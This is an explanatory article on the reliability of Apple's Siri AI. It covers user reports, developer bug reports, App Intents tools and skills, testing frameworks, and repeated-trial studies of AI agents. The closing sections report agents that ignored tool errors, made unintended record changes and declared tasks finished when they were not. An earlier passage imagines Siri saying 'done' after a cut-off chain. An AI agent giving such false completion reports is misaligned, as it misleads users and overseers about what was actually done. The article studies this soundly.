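davep reported the worst slowdown, the 20-second timers on the watch. His iPhone was no better: it either kept him waiting without doing anything or eventually told him that Siri wasn't working. He believes he has lost the benefit of voice handling on the watch itself, a fairly recent feature.

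The slowness may come from sending commands to Apple's servers, which takes longer than handling them on the device. Wirth's airplane-mode test indicated that even simple commands now depend on those servers.

This explanation is incomplete, though. Podfeet got the answer about her donation in a second or two, and searching old emails is surely harder than opening a door. The setting may explain part of the difference, since she typed that question while recording a video but gave the garage door command by voice, through a watch on the street. But davep had trouble on the phone too. Without timings for the same command on the same device, nobody outside Apple can separate the effects of the server, the watch and the local network.

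### Which summer faults lasted until autumn

Testers had praised Siri AI's searching from the start. In June, Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's presentation using questions about the reviewer's own life, and nearly all the results were as good as Apple's. Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026) was enthusiastic after just over a month of daily use. In August, *The New Siri AI* called the assistant "reliably intelligent" despite "bugs and glitches and edge-case quirks".

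Siri AI was weak at actions across several apps in June and remained so. In *I spent a week with Siri AI*, Velasco (2026) tested the first developer beta on an iPhone 17 Pro. A task that spanned several apps failed, largely because other companies hadn't yet built the connections, and Tom's Guide called this "a massive handicap". Snell was still asking for more app connections in September, and by the end of November only developers and their testers could try the new ones.

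Slowness on the watch also outlasted the summer, at least for some owners: podfeet was still waiting for the garage door in late October.

Errors on simple factual questions may have become less common. Pogue's log contains nothing like the forum users' trouble with Friday the 13th. Siri answered all four of his questions about public facts without an error message, though its answer about food sent him to a locked building. Four answers on one phone can't show that Apple has fixed the fault for everyone who had it.

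### Did searching improve while simple commands got worse?

The evidence for better searching is strong. Pogue, podfeet, Heer and Snell all found the assistant far more capable than before, and so did Persaud in a vacation search described in one of BGR's most critical articles. Heer also tried the same set of requests twice, eight years apart. In Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, the older Siri always had trouble with a request for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", while the first developer version of Siri AI handled it flawlessly. Because the wording was the same both times, the improvement can't have come from Heer learning to ask better questions.

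Adorno disagrees, having found that Siri AI mostly guesses and struggles even with Apple's own apps. This may be partly because the testers searched for different things. Many of the successful searches were for a single fact in a single document: a booking number, a delivery date, or a sentence about someone's career in an email. Adorno wanted the book titles mentioned in a chat with a friend, which could be scattered over many messages and never labelled as books. But Persaud's search did find a detail in a group chat, so Siri AI can find some things in conversations, and Adorno's repeated indexing trouble could be the real cause.

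The claim that simple commands got worse is weaker, because some testers found that they had improved. Techlicious compared the old and new assistants for two weeks during the summer. The reviewer asked Siri AI to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri AI named those at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when asked. Viticci also thought the new assistant was better at everyday Siri tasks.

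These accounts are compatible if Siri AI improved at one stage of a request and declined at another. The alarm test succeeded because Siri AI understood what "those" meant, while Heer, podfeet and davep complain about the wait after commands whose meaning was clear. On this reading, Siri AI understands and finds more, but for some owners short commands take longer or sometimes fail.

Expectations also affect the pattern. The older Siri rarely failed at reminders, alarms and smart lights, according to SlashGear's *15 Things You Should Never Ask Siri*. Christoffel had relied on it for little besides reminders, timers, music and messages while driving. Suppose, with invented figures, that timers used to work 99 times in 100 and now work 92, while searches of old emails went from never working to working 85 times in 100. Owners would call the timers broken and the searches amazing, although the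 timers would still be more dependable. The records are much better evidence of how Siri's reliability has changed than of how reliable it is now, which is what someone needs to know before trusting an assistant with a payment.

Usage logs can also understate failures, because people stop asking for things that fail. In *Siri's Accuracy Continues to Improve* (2013), a blogger complained that Siri had refused almost half of his requests over the previous year, and that he had gone from using it almost daily to once or twice a month. His biggest problem with it was "Reliability, not quality of answers". If an owner stops asking Siri to control the lights because it often fails, but keeps asking about flights, the log will show fewer failures even if the software hasn't changed.

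Repeating one command would avoid most of these problems. An owner could ask Siri AI to set a five-minute timer many times on the same phone in the same room, do the same with Siri Classic, and time both. If an assistant completed 59 attempts without a failure, the owner could be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time on that phone (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Showing a success rate above 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 attempts without a failure. Even at davep's 20 seconds each, 299 attempts would take about 100 minutes, although the owner might have to spread them over several days because of Apple's daily limits.

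## How Siri AI will act inside third-party apps

Podfeet's Telegram messages are the only actions in a third-party app that the autumn records describe in any detail. Apple wants to make such actions routine, and on 3 November 2026 it opened the Developer Preview, a test programme in which any developer can connect an app to Siri AI. In the announcement, quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (2026), Apple promises actions "from checking a delivery to booking a reservation to placing an order". A mistaken order costs money, so it is usually more serious than a mistake about a delivery.

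### Schemas and set phrases

Apps use Apple's App Intents framework to declare actions and content that the system can use. An app intent is a single action, such as adding a player to a team. The player and the team are entities, Apple's term for the items that actions work on.

Before the preview, Siri AI could use an app's action only if the developer had declared it and it matched a schema, a type of action that Apple had defined in advance, such as sending a message. Apple (2026) confirmed this in a question-and-answer session for developers in June. Schemas are grouped into domains such as calendar, reminders and messages, and many apps fit none of them. One developer at the session had a time-tracking app that didn't quite match the timer or calendar types, and another pointed out that there was no schema for finance. On Apple's developer forum, a participant in *Confused about App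 Intents integration in iOS27* (zulfishah, 2026) called the documentation on custom actions "ambiguous and at times contradictory".

Apple's engineers suggested two substitutes. The first was a general search schema. If someone asked to order a bicycle on a marketplace app, Siri would open the app's search, and the user would still choose the bicycle and pay for it there.

The second was an App Shortcut, which links one action to a set phrase that names the app. Morgan (2026), in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, gives an example from Elite Hoops, his app for basketball coaches. A coach asks Siri to "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri asks for the team, name, position and jersey number. The coach has to remember the phrase, but using it leaves little doubt about which app and action the coach means.

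Apple has struggled with fixed lists of actions before. In 2021, iOS 15 dropped Siri's built-in commands for booking rides and paying bills, probably because few developers had adopted them, according to 9to5Mac. Uber had supported ride booking from the start but removed it in 2018.

Siri AI worked with a few third-party apps before November. In the third test version of iOS 27, it could read an electric car's remaining battery charge from the Ford app and from Tessie, an app for Tesla owners, after asking the user's permission. It couldn't do this with Tesla's own app, and a 9to5Mac writer who tried the feature with his own car couldn't get it to work.

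### What tools and skills add

In the preview, an action no longer has to fit a schema. A developer can mark an app intent as a tool, and Siri AI may then call it directly from an ordinary request. In *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, Voorhees (2026) compares this to how coding assistants such as Claude Code use outside tools.

Morgan expects a coach to be able to ask Siri, in a single request, to add Maya to the Tigers as a point guard with number 12 and then open the team. Siri AI would have to find the Tigers, put each detail in the right field, add Maya and open the team's page. Morgan published this example the day after the preview opened and had not yet marked the actions as tools, so it illustrates what Apple designed the system to do and isn't a test result.

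For longer requests, an app can also supply a skill, a text file of instructions on how to combine tool calls. The file opens with a short name and description, and the rest is ordinary prose. According to Apple's documentation, quoted in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026), the instructions should cover which app intent to use for each step, in what order, how to tell similar items apart, and "what not to do". Morgan's sample skill tells Siri to add to a coach's existing notes unless the coach asks to replace them, and to clear up any doubt about the recipient before sharing a play.

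Such instructions are less dependable than program code. If the code of Elite Hoops required a second tap before notes could be overwritten, it would do so every time. The sentence in the skill works only if the language model reads it, recognises the situation it describes and follows it. If a coach knows two people called Jones but the assistant's search finds only one, the recipient will seem unambiguous and the instruction to ask won't be triggered.

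Apple is writing skills for its own apps too. Viticci found three in the first beta of iOS 27.3, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes. Apple's skills for managing files compare the new tools to shell commands, which programmers type to move or rename files. Language models are trained on vast numbers of these commands, so the comparison lets the model draw on that training when it uses the new tools.

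An App Intents action that works well in either Siri AI or Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations by hand, may work badly in the other. Tsai quotes the developer Anders Borum, who is very happy with the change but sometimes wants a different version of an action for each. A person building an automation can inspect and test each action before relying on it, whereas Siri AI has to pick one on the spot from what the developer has declared.

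### From favourite sneakers to a sent message

Apple's documentation includes a request that involves two companies' apps. The user asks Siri to "send my favorite sneakers to my partner" and names a messaging app. As Apple describes it, Siri finds the sneakers the user has marked as favourites, works out who the partner is, finds that person in Contacts, and sends the details through the messaging app.

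The code of the iOS 27.3 beta shows more of the machinery. It calls the part of Siri AI that organises such work the "agentic planner", and Viticci lists the components that handle skills. Apple's example doesn't say whether the request would need a skill. If the shopping app supplied one, the request would probably go like this:

1. The planner starts with a list of the available skills, which contains their names and descriptions but not their full instructions. One entry might say that the skill helps people find and share products they have saved.
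2. The planner loads the full text of that skill. The text might explain that "favourites" are items the user has marked with a heart, as opposed to the ones the user buys most often.
3. It chooses the tools: a search in the shopping app, a lookup in Contacts, and the messaging app's action for sending.
4. It fills in the parameters, the details that each tool needs. The search needs a type of product, and the sending action needs a recipient and something to send.
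5. The apps carry out the calls, and the result of one becomes the input of the next. The search returns a pair of sneakers, and the messaging app receives their details.
6. Siri AI reports that it has sent the message. It may instead come back with a question from the skill, such as which of two favourite pairs the user meant.

Steps 3 to 5 may repeat, since the planner probably can't fill in the message until the search has found the shoes. A simple request, such as asking when a parcel will arrive, might need only one tool and no skill.

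In the fifth step, content has to move from one company's app to another's. Apple's engineers explained in June that developers use a system called Transferable to choose what data their apps can export and import. The shopping app might offer a picture, a name and a link, while the messaging app might accept only text. The partner would then receive less than the user expected, even though both apps worked as their developers intended.

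The request can also mix old and new connections. Sending the message can use a schema, because messaging is one of Apple's established domains. Finding the favourite sneakers is more likely to depend on custom content that Apple has never tested.

### What a fault at each step would do

The table follows the sneakers request and gives one possible fault for each step. The faults are hypothetical.

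| Step | Possible fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the skill descriptions | The planner overlooks the shopping app's skill | It continues without the app's guidance |
| Loading the skill | The model misses the line about asking which pair | It picks a pair without asking |
| Choosing tools | It calls the tool that orders sneakers | An unwanted purchase |
| Filling in parameters | It takes "partner" to mean a business partner | The right message goes to the wrong person |
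| Carrying out calls and passing results | The search returns an out-of-date list of favourites | The messaging app correctly sends the wrong shoes |
| Reporting | Siri AI says it sent a message that the app rejected | The user waits for a reply that won't come |

A fault in the first two steps may go unnoticed for a long time. The tools are still available without the skill, so the request will often succeed anyway. It fails only when it needs the missing guidance, for instance when the user has two favourite pairs. To the user, the assistant seems to work on some days and not on others.

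Errors in the parameters are difficult for the app to catch. If a messaging app receives a valid contact and a valid message, it can't detect that the user meant someone else. The developer could have the app show the recipient before sending, but the user would still have to check that it's the right person.

An omission like the one in the half-read grocery list is also harder to notice in a chain of actions, because the user may never hear or see a list that passes directly from one app to another.

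Some chains will stop partway, after several calls have taken effect. If Siri AI adds Maya to the Tigers but then fails to open the team, the coach may assume nothing happened and repeat the request, which would add Maya a second time. Morgan could prevent this by having Elite Hoops reject a second player with the same name and number, and a shop could similarly check for duplicate orders.

### Forty tools, 32 calls and Apple's servers

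Apple told developers about several limits in two online group labs in November. Voorhees reports that an app can offer at most 40 tools, so developers of large apps will have to leave some functions out. A short list should make it easier for the model to choose the right tool within one app. But the limit applies to each app, so a phone with 25 connected apps that offer 20 tools each would have 500.

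A skill can chain up to 32 tool calls. The sneakers need only about three, but a repetitive job could reach the limit. Suppose a coach asks Siri AI to enter a squad of 20 players, and each player takes one call to check for an existing entry and another to add the new one. The job needs 40 calls, so the chain would end after the sixteenth player. If Siri AI named the four missing players, the coach could add them, but a plain "done" would be another false report. The limit also doesn't show how often a chain of that length succeeds, and each extra call is another opportunity for a fault.

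Requests that use tools go through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI processing, so they need an internet connection even for an action as small as adding a name to a list stored on the phone. Losing the connection between two tool calls could leave the job half done.

Actions that use the servers are also subject to Siri AI's daily limits. Apple hasn't published a fixed number of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple plans to sell expanded access but had announced no price by early November. Because developers don't know or control the limit, they can't promise customers that an action will always be available.

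### Why Apple still recommends schemas

In the November labs, Apple told developers that schemas were still their best chance of getting Siri to respond, because Apple had already made sure they work. On its developer pages, Apple describes schemas as structures that Siri "understands deeply".

Apple defines schema actions such as "send message" in advance, including the details they need, so it can test thousands of ways of asking for them and correct the model where it fails. Each correction then helps every app that uses the schema. With a custom tool, the model has to rely on the developer's names and descriptions for an action that Apple may never have seen. For example, a model could confuse "press break", a basketball term for beating a full-court defence, with a break in the schedule.

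An Apple tutorial shows how flexible a schema can be. A user asks who is coming to a picnic, then tells Siri to move it to noon and immediately changes the time to 11:30. Siri asks for confirmation, moves the event, and then takes a request to text the guests. The demonstration was prepared, so it doesn't show how often such requests succeed.

Schemas also don't guarantee reliability. Adorno had trouble finding things in Messages and Calendar, even though Apple makes both apps and has defined schemas for what they do. If searches in those apps still fail for some users, custom tools are unlikely to do better at first.

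Apple's engineers said in June that one app could use schemas from several domains alongside its own custom actions. A restaurant app could make a booking with a custom action and record it with a calendar schema. The booking itself would then depend on the custom action, which is the less tested connection.

### Requests that don't name the app

Users have to say the app's name to run an App Shortcut, but they can often leave it out when a request uses a tool. Tsai quotes an example from 9to5Mac about a ride-sharing app with a Live Activity, a status display that stays on the screen while the car is on its way. If the passenger says "change the ride address", Siri should connect the request to that app. According to Radar Digital, users can also leave out the name when the app is open or has already come up in the conversation.

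Letting the passenger make a request without a set phrase or the app's name is more convenient, and it removes a common cause of failure, since people forget set phrases. But Siri AI then has to pick the app before it can choose among that app's tools, of which there are at most 40. If it picks the wrong app, every later choice will be wrong too.

The choice is easy when one ride is the only thing in progress. But if the passenger has also booked a car for a parent through a second company, the request could apply to either ride, and the wrong choice would send the parent's car to the passenger's destination. Even with a single ride, "address" could mean the pickup point or the destination.

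Requests in set phrases and requests in free wording also tend to fail differently. If a user gets a set phrase wrong, Siri usually finds no match and does nothing in the app. A model that interprets free wording can nearly always find a rough match, so some requests that used to fail harmlessly could become wrong actions. Whether errors increase overall depends on how often Siri AI asks the user to choose when two apps fit equally well.

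Users can still name the app when a mistake would be costly. That helps, although naming Telegram didn't always work for podfeet.

### Who can use the preview, and when

The preview works with the 27.3 betas for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. Apple didn't mention the watch in its announcement, so complaints about slow or silent watches may matter less for the first app actions than complaints about phones.

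Developers can try the new connections in development builds and share them with internal testers, but can't yet offer them to the public. App Store submissions open in spring 2027 (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*). Voorhees expects the finished iOS 27.3 in January, based on Apple's past schedule. People who install it then will probably wait some months before Siri AI can use custom tools in the apps they download.

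Siri AI's usual device, language and region restrictions also apply. A developer in the European Union can therefore test on a Mac, but that helps little if the app runs only on the iPhone.

The Health and Safari additions in the second 27.3 beta concern Apple's own apps. There is no sign that this or any later beta has raised the limits on tools and skills or brought the spring date forward. Apple has not yet set the final terms of use and the policies for apps that connect to Siri AI, according to Radar Digital.

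Until spring, these actions will mostly be used by the developers who built them. Developers know which tools their app has and what they are called, so they are likely to phrase requests to match. Morgan would ask for "press break plays" because he labelled them that way, while another coach might ask for "the stuff we run against a full-court press". Successful internal tests could therefore overstate how well the actions will work for the public.

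## What developers' bug reports and Apple's testing tools show

Developers' bug reports are the most direct public evidence of how Siri handles actions in third-party apps. They usually include the system version, the exact phrase and the app's logs, which most of the November complaints lack. But the detailed reports all predate the 27.3 betas. They concern schemas and the set phrases of App Shortcuts, and some involve the older Siri.

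### The grocery request that ended at the Home app

Elegant Cook, an app with a grocery list, has three App Shortcuts in Dutch, for adding an item, reading out the list and checking an item off. Its developer reported on Apple's *App Intents* forum that Siri had trouble with all three. This was the older Siri, because the iPad ran iPadOS 26.6.1 and Siri AI needs version 27 of Apple's operating systems. Siri AI had also not been released in Dutch.

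Every phrase included the app's name. When the user asked to add groceries or hear the list, Siri asked whether to use Elegant Cook or Apple's Notes, and completed the request once the user chose Elegant Cook. When the user asked to check off an item, Siri didn't offer that choice and told them to download Apple's Home app to use Intercom, which sends spoken messages between devices in a household. A request to open Elegant Cook worked.

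The developer could rule out several explanations from the iPad's diagnostic records. Siri had recognized the app's name correctly, App Shortcuts were switched on, and the check-off action was among Siri's candidate actions. The app declares no actions for Notes or Home that could have caused the error. Siri failed when choosing between apps, and redirected the request to Home before any of the app's grocery code ran.

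The Dutch word *boodschap* may be part of the explanation. It can mean a shopping item or a message, and Intercom sends messages. But this ambiguity can't be the whole cause, because Siri had the app's name and had already found the right action.

The developer was careful not to call this a proven fault in Siri. The records cover only the check-off request, and because the developer works on Windows, they couldn't use the App Shortcuts Preview in Xcode, Apple's programming software for the Mac. In the post, the developer asked Apple which setting to correct, how to tell a mistake in the app from a fault in Siri, and whether there is a workaround. After two days, the post had 385 views and no reply.

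Sending the user to the Home app is useless but harmless, and answering the question about Notes takes the user a few seconds. If Siri had picked Notes without asking, it would have put the groceries in the wrong app, where the user might not look for them.

### Cases from iOS 27

Another developer on the same forum had an app that worked entirely by voice on iOS 27.0 until the developer turned on Siri AI. One App Shortcut then stopped working with any of its phrases, while several other shortcuts kept working. Siri AI responded to some of the failed phrases by saying the app didn't support the action, and to others by telling the user to open the app.

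This is the most relevant case because it compares the same app before and after the switch to Siri AI. The app's code is unlikely to be at fault, since it had just worked. Siri AI could then take only actions that fit a schema, so some refusals could be by design. But that rule can't easily explain why only one App Shortcut failed, because the developer had found no schema that suited the app and the other shortcuts still worked.

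A fault in a photo app had a much clearer cause. Its developer had adopted Apple's schema for editing photos, and found that Siri could use it on iPadOS 27.0 only if the code named the photo type "AssetEntity". Apple's guidance allows developers to choose their own names, but "PhotoAssetEntity" and "FooAssetEntity" failed even after clean installs and a restart. Because only the name changed, this is strong evidence of a bug in Apple's software. It also shows that an app can follow a schema correctly and still not work with Siri.

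Passing content between apps, as in Apple's example of the favourite sneakers, also caused trouble. A developer wanted people viewing a picture in Photos to be able to ask Siri for a filter from another app. Siri identified the right filter but never attached the picture. When the developer instead asked Siri to open the picture in the app, Siri launched the app without it. The developer suspected that Apple's system could transfer contacts and places but not images, which would make this a missing capability.

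Siri can also find the right action but lose a detail of the request. In Apple's *App Intents & Siri Q&A*, held in June, a developer described an app that gives information about street corners in New York. Siri recognised a request for "Madison and 50th" but then asked whether the user meant 44, 50, 84 or 96, which is annoying but safer than guessing.

The requests these developers describe ended in a refusal, an error, an unnecessary question or an app that opened and did nothing more. None of the developers describes Siri changing the wrong data, perhaps partly because requests that use set phrases tend to fail harmlessly.

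### Why the app's own logs are empty

An app can record what happens only after Siri calls its code. If Siri sends the request elsewhere, the app's log looks the same as if the user had never spoken. The developer then has to find the cause by testing other ways to trigger the same action.

The Italian developer of PetroCheck, an app for finding fuel, tested its Siri phrase for finding nearby fuel on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with a beta of iOS 27.2 and Siri AI off. The phrase produced only a general error message. The same action worked from the Shortcuts app, and it worked by voice when the developer saved it as a personal shortcut and asked for it by name. The developer then built a second app with one very simple action, and its phrase also failed.

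Each of these checks narrows the search, as does turning Siri AI off.

| Check | What success suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Run the action in Shortcuts | The action's code works |
| Save it as a personal shortcut and ask for that by name | Siri can hear the user and start the action |
| Say the original phrase with Siri AI turned off | The app's description is good enough for the older Siri |
| Say the original phrase on a second device | The fault may lie in the first device's settings or data |

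For PetroCheck, the checks suggest that the problem is in the link between the phrase and the action. The phone's system logs support this, since they contain an error about a shortcut that Siri couldn't find. But Apple's software had hidden the shortcut's name in the log, so the developer couldn't tell which one Siri had been looking for. The forum post had no replies after six days.

A setting that neither the app nor Siri shows can also cause a failure. One developer's Apple Watch, running watchOS 26.6, recognized a phrase correctly but searched for a business in Maps. The same phrase worked on a second watch. The developer suspected that someone had dismissed a prompt to turn on the app's shortcuts months earlier, and that the watch still stored that answer after the app had been deleted and reinstalled. The developer found no setting on the watch to reverse it.

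Sometimes the developer is at fault. In *Supporting legacy INAddTasksIntent and the new .reminders.createReminder App Intent schema*, a post on the fourth beta of iOS 27, jasonmarr reported that Siri kept using an app's old connection for adding items to a list and ignored the new one. The test phone turned out not to have Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that includes Siri AI. On a phone that did, Siri used the new connection.

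Developers who suspect that Siri caused a failure have few ways to prove it. In the thread *App Intents + Siri AI*, from the early iOS 27 betas, a developer complained that Siri would refuse a request, then carry it out after being told "yes you can". An Apple employee replied that the only way to investigate was to capture a sysdiagnose, a large bundle of system logs, immediately after the failure and send it to Apple. Siri's engineers could then see "exactly where the routing confidence dropped". The app's developer can't see this, so can't easily tell whether a clearer description of the action would have helped.

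Intermittent faults make this harder. Another developer in the thread wrote of App Shortcut phrases that "half the time it doesn't work". At that rate, a phrase tried once after a change to the app would still have an even chance of working if the change did nothing.

### Tests that call an action by name

Apple's main testing tool for these connections is a framework called App Intents Testing. A developer writes a short program that names an action, fills in its details and runs it on a device. In Apple's demonstration with a calendar app, five lines of code created a red calendar called Occupy Saturn, and the presenter then checked the phone to confirm it was there.

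Apple's *App Intents Testing* describes a framework that runs an app's actions from outside the app, as Siri and Shortcuts do. In *Sirikit to AppIntent Migration*, Ravi asked how to confirm that Siri AI could find an action through natural language. An Apple engineer recommended the framework and said that passing tests mean "the system can actually reach your intent".

That answers only part of Ravi's question. The test specifies the action and its details, so Siri doesn't have to understand a sentence or choose between apps, the stages where most of the reported cases went wrong. One developer adopted the schema for creating reminders, and the tests passed and the actions appeared in Shortcuts, but Siri still replied that it couldn't add items to the app.

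### What Siri Evaluations may measure

A newer Apple tool comes closer to testing Siri's choices. AI Strides' *Apple opens Siri AI app integrations to developers* (2026) describes Siri Evaluations, a framework that lets developers script requests and measure the responses. This account is second-hand, from the news site Unite.AI. It also mentions a Siri Integration Advisor in Xcode, which comments on how a developer has set up an app's connection.

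A test case in Siri Evaluations must therefore contain at least a request, but the account doesn't explain how the tool scores a response. Apple's documentation for App Intents Testing offers a clue, because it includes ways to state the action, details and result the developer expects, and a way to identify one of the app's skills. These parts would make more sense in a test where Siri chooses the action, since a test that calls an action by name hardly needs to state the expected action. However, Apple's page doesn't mention Siri Evaluations.

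A tool with a similar name, described in Apple's *Evaluations*, instead measures AI features that developers build into their own apps. It can check whether a model called the expected tools in the right order and with the right details, and it can use a second language model to judge qualities such as tone. A comparable test for the basketball app Elite Hoops would pair the request to add Maya to the Tigers with the calls Siri AI should make. It would fail if Siri AI chose the wrong team or gave Maya the wrong number.

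In a session on that framework, Apple said that ordinary functional tests "can't verify probabilistic behavior" and that developers need to know how often a feature produces unexpected results. The same applies to Siri AI, but AI Strides doesn't say whether Siri Evaluations runs a request more than once. A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because by the Wilson formula it is consistent with a true success rate as low as 21 per cent. Twenty successes in 20 attempts would raise that lower limit to 84 per cent.

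Testing an app with 40 tools, using five wordings for each tool and 20 attempts at each wording, would take 4,000 requests. Unless Apple exempts developers from Siri AI's daily limits, a full test could take many days.

### What scripted requests leave out

If the scripts are text, they bypass the microphone, so a test would miss a watch that doesn't wake, an accent that Siri handles badly or a name that it mishears. The developer would have to test those by speaking, preferably with help from people with different voices.

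Siri AI's behavior also depends on which other apps are on the phone. Siri had to choose between Elegant Cook and Notes because both could plausibly hold a grocery list. A developer's test phone may have only one such app connected to Siri AI, while a customer's phone has three. AI Strides suggests testing requests both with the app open and with it in the background. It reports that users still need to say the app's name when the app is in the background. That should prevent some mix-ups, but Elegant Cook's users had said the name too.

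Test data is also tidier than a real person's. The calendar app in Apple's demonstration started with three calendars, all with distinct names. Someone who has used a phone for ten years may have duplicate contacts, abandoned lists and two calendars called Family, so an action that passes every scripted test can still pick the wrong calendar.

Apple advises developers to combine automated tests with trials on a device. In *model variants with Siri AI as it relates to App Intents*, a developer asked whether actions would behave differently on the newest iPhones, which run larger models. An Apple engineer answered that developers could try Siri on any device that supports Apple Intelligence. The engineer gave no figures comparing the models, so developers would have to test on both kinds of phone to be sure.

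Developers in the European Union can't follow this advice fully. The post *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI* points out that they cannot try Siri AI on an iPhone or iPad, and that automated tests don't replace doing so. Their apps may therefore reach customers elsewhere before they have ever spoken to Siri AI on a phone.

### How much carries over to the new app actions

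Developers go to a support forum when something breaks, so these posts can't show how often Siri misdirects requests. Tsai collected first reactions to the preview that are mostly enthusiastic, but they can't show this either, because developers were praising what Apple now allowed them to build, and the quoted comments contain no counts of successful requests.

Some of the faults may not affect tools. PetroCheck's phrase failed because Siri couldn't connect it to an action, and a tool doesn't depend on a set phrase. The Dutch and Italian cases involved the older Siri, which may choose between apps very differently from Siri AI's language models.

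Other weaknesses are more likely to carry over. Tools still use App Intents, so a bug like the one with the photo type's name could make a tool unreachable too. Trouble choosing between apps will matter even more when requests are freely worded. Unless Apple lets developers see more of Siri AI's decisions, a misdirected request will still leave nothing in the log of the app that should have received it.

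Developers can test custom actions in the 27.3 betas before customers use them, and they need no special permission from Apple, according to Rijo (2026) in *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers*. A developer who published the results of repeated requests, including the failures, would provide the first real figures on how reliably Siri AI uses a third-party app.

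## What repeated experiments show about AI agents that use apps

Since 2024, researchers have measured how consistent AI agents are by giving them the same task several times and counting the successes. Pogue tried each of his 125 requests only once, so his test couldn't measure consistency. Most of the experiments use simulated shops, offices or phones, and none of those described here tests Siri AI. But many of the agents work much as Siri AI will in other companies' apps. They read a request, choose from a list of tools and fill in the details.

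### Average success and success every time

An agent's average success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. Repeat-trial success, written pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in the test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed the measure for jobs such as customer service, where an agent must get the same request right for every customer.

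If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. Suppose an agent books a table correctly in three attempts out of four. There are six ways to pick two of the four attempts, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50 per cent. Average success is 75 per cent.

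A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In the same example, pass@2 is 100 per cent, because only one attempt failed, so every pair of attempts includes a success. This measure suits a programmer who can test several versions of code and keep the one that works. It is a poor guide to an assistant that sends messages, because the recipient gets the failed attempts too.

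The original test simulated conversations with customers of a shop and an airline. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25 per cent. If it had had a 61 per cent chance at every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent (0.61⁸). The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed others. These scores are long out of date, but newer results show the same pattern.

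### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Another language model played the customer or employee, who often left out details until the agent asked for them.

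The set-up resembles an app connected to Siri AI in some ways. The agents had 27 to 38 tools, depending on the business, while Apple allows an app up to 40. They also had to follow a written policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words, much as Siri AI has to follow the instructions in a skill. After each attempt, software compared the business's records with the correct result. The attempt failed if any record was wrong, missing or extra.

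The table shows four of the models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed all 20 times | Tasks completed sometimes | Tasks never completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (48%) | 160 (32%) | 106 (21%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25%) | 334 (66%) | 45 (9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (46%) | 129 (25%) | 147 (29%) |
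| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13%) | 408 (80%) | 31 (6%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on more than three times as many tasks. It was also much more likely to fail a task every time, so its failures are more predictable than Kimi K3's.

The failures are heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had had a 66.5 per cent chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would probably not have completed any of them all 20 times.

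Better average performance also doesn't guarantee consistency. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally successful on average, but GPT-5.4 succeeded every time on only about half as many tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that improving an agent's capability doesn't automatically make it more reliable. It divides reliability into four parts: consistency, how well an agent copes with changed conditions, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. Twenty identical attempts measure only consistency.

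The test's strict grading lowered the scores. The software counted a refund as a failure if the agent gave the support ticket the wrong status, even though the customer might be happy with the refund. It also counted server errors as failures, which is reasonable from a user's point of view, but those failures aren't evidence about the model's choices.

The simulated customers sometimes made things up, which was another source of error. In an audit of 19,390 of their replies, two language models flagged about 6 per cent as unsupported by the facts of the task, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The rate was under 2 per cent in the conversations with Claude Opus 5, so invented facts can explain few of its failures.

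Results also varied a lot by type of business. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts at the shop tasks but only 50 per cent at the hotel tasks. So an assistant that reliably reorders groceries may be much less reliable at changing a reservation.

### Failed attempts that look finished

By far the most common problem was that the agent failed to recover when a tool returned an error, rejected a request because some condition wasn't met, or found nothing. Li and colleagues put about 80 per cent of failures in this category on average, and 96 to 97 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. Adorno's random book titles may have had a similar cause.

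The researchers classed only about 2 per cent of those two models' failures as wrong changes to records. The figure is low partly because each failed attempt got a single label, and tool problems took priority. If a search failed and the agent then changed the wrong booking, the attempt would count as a tool problem. A separate comparison of records for 12 models found unintended extra changes in 43 per cent of failed attempts and at least one wrong value in 78 per cent.

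Many failed attempts would also have looked successful from outside, and an app's log of them could look normal. In 67 per cent of the nearly 80,000 failures in the comparison, the agent had used a tool that changes records, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and it had declared the conversation finished without asking anything further.

These were not necessarily all false reports, because the agent may have admitted a problem in its closing message. The researchers checked that message in only 30 of the 507 tasks, so some attempts they counted as successes may also have ended with a wrong account of what the agent did. *Coati* (2026), a study of an agent for Android phones, measures this problem more directly with a false-completion rate, which counts tasks that the agent declares complete but an independent check finds undone.

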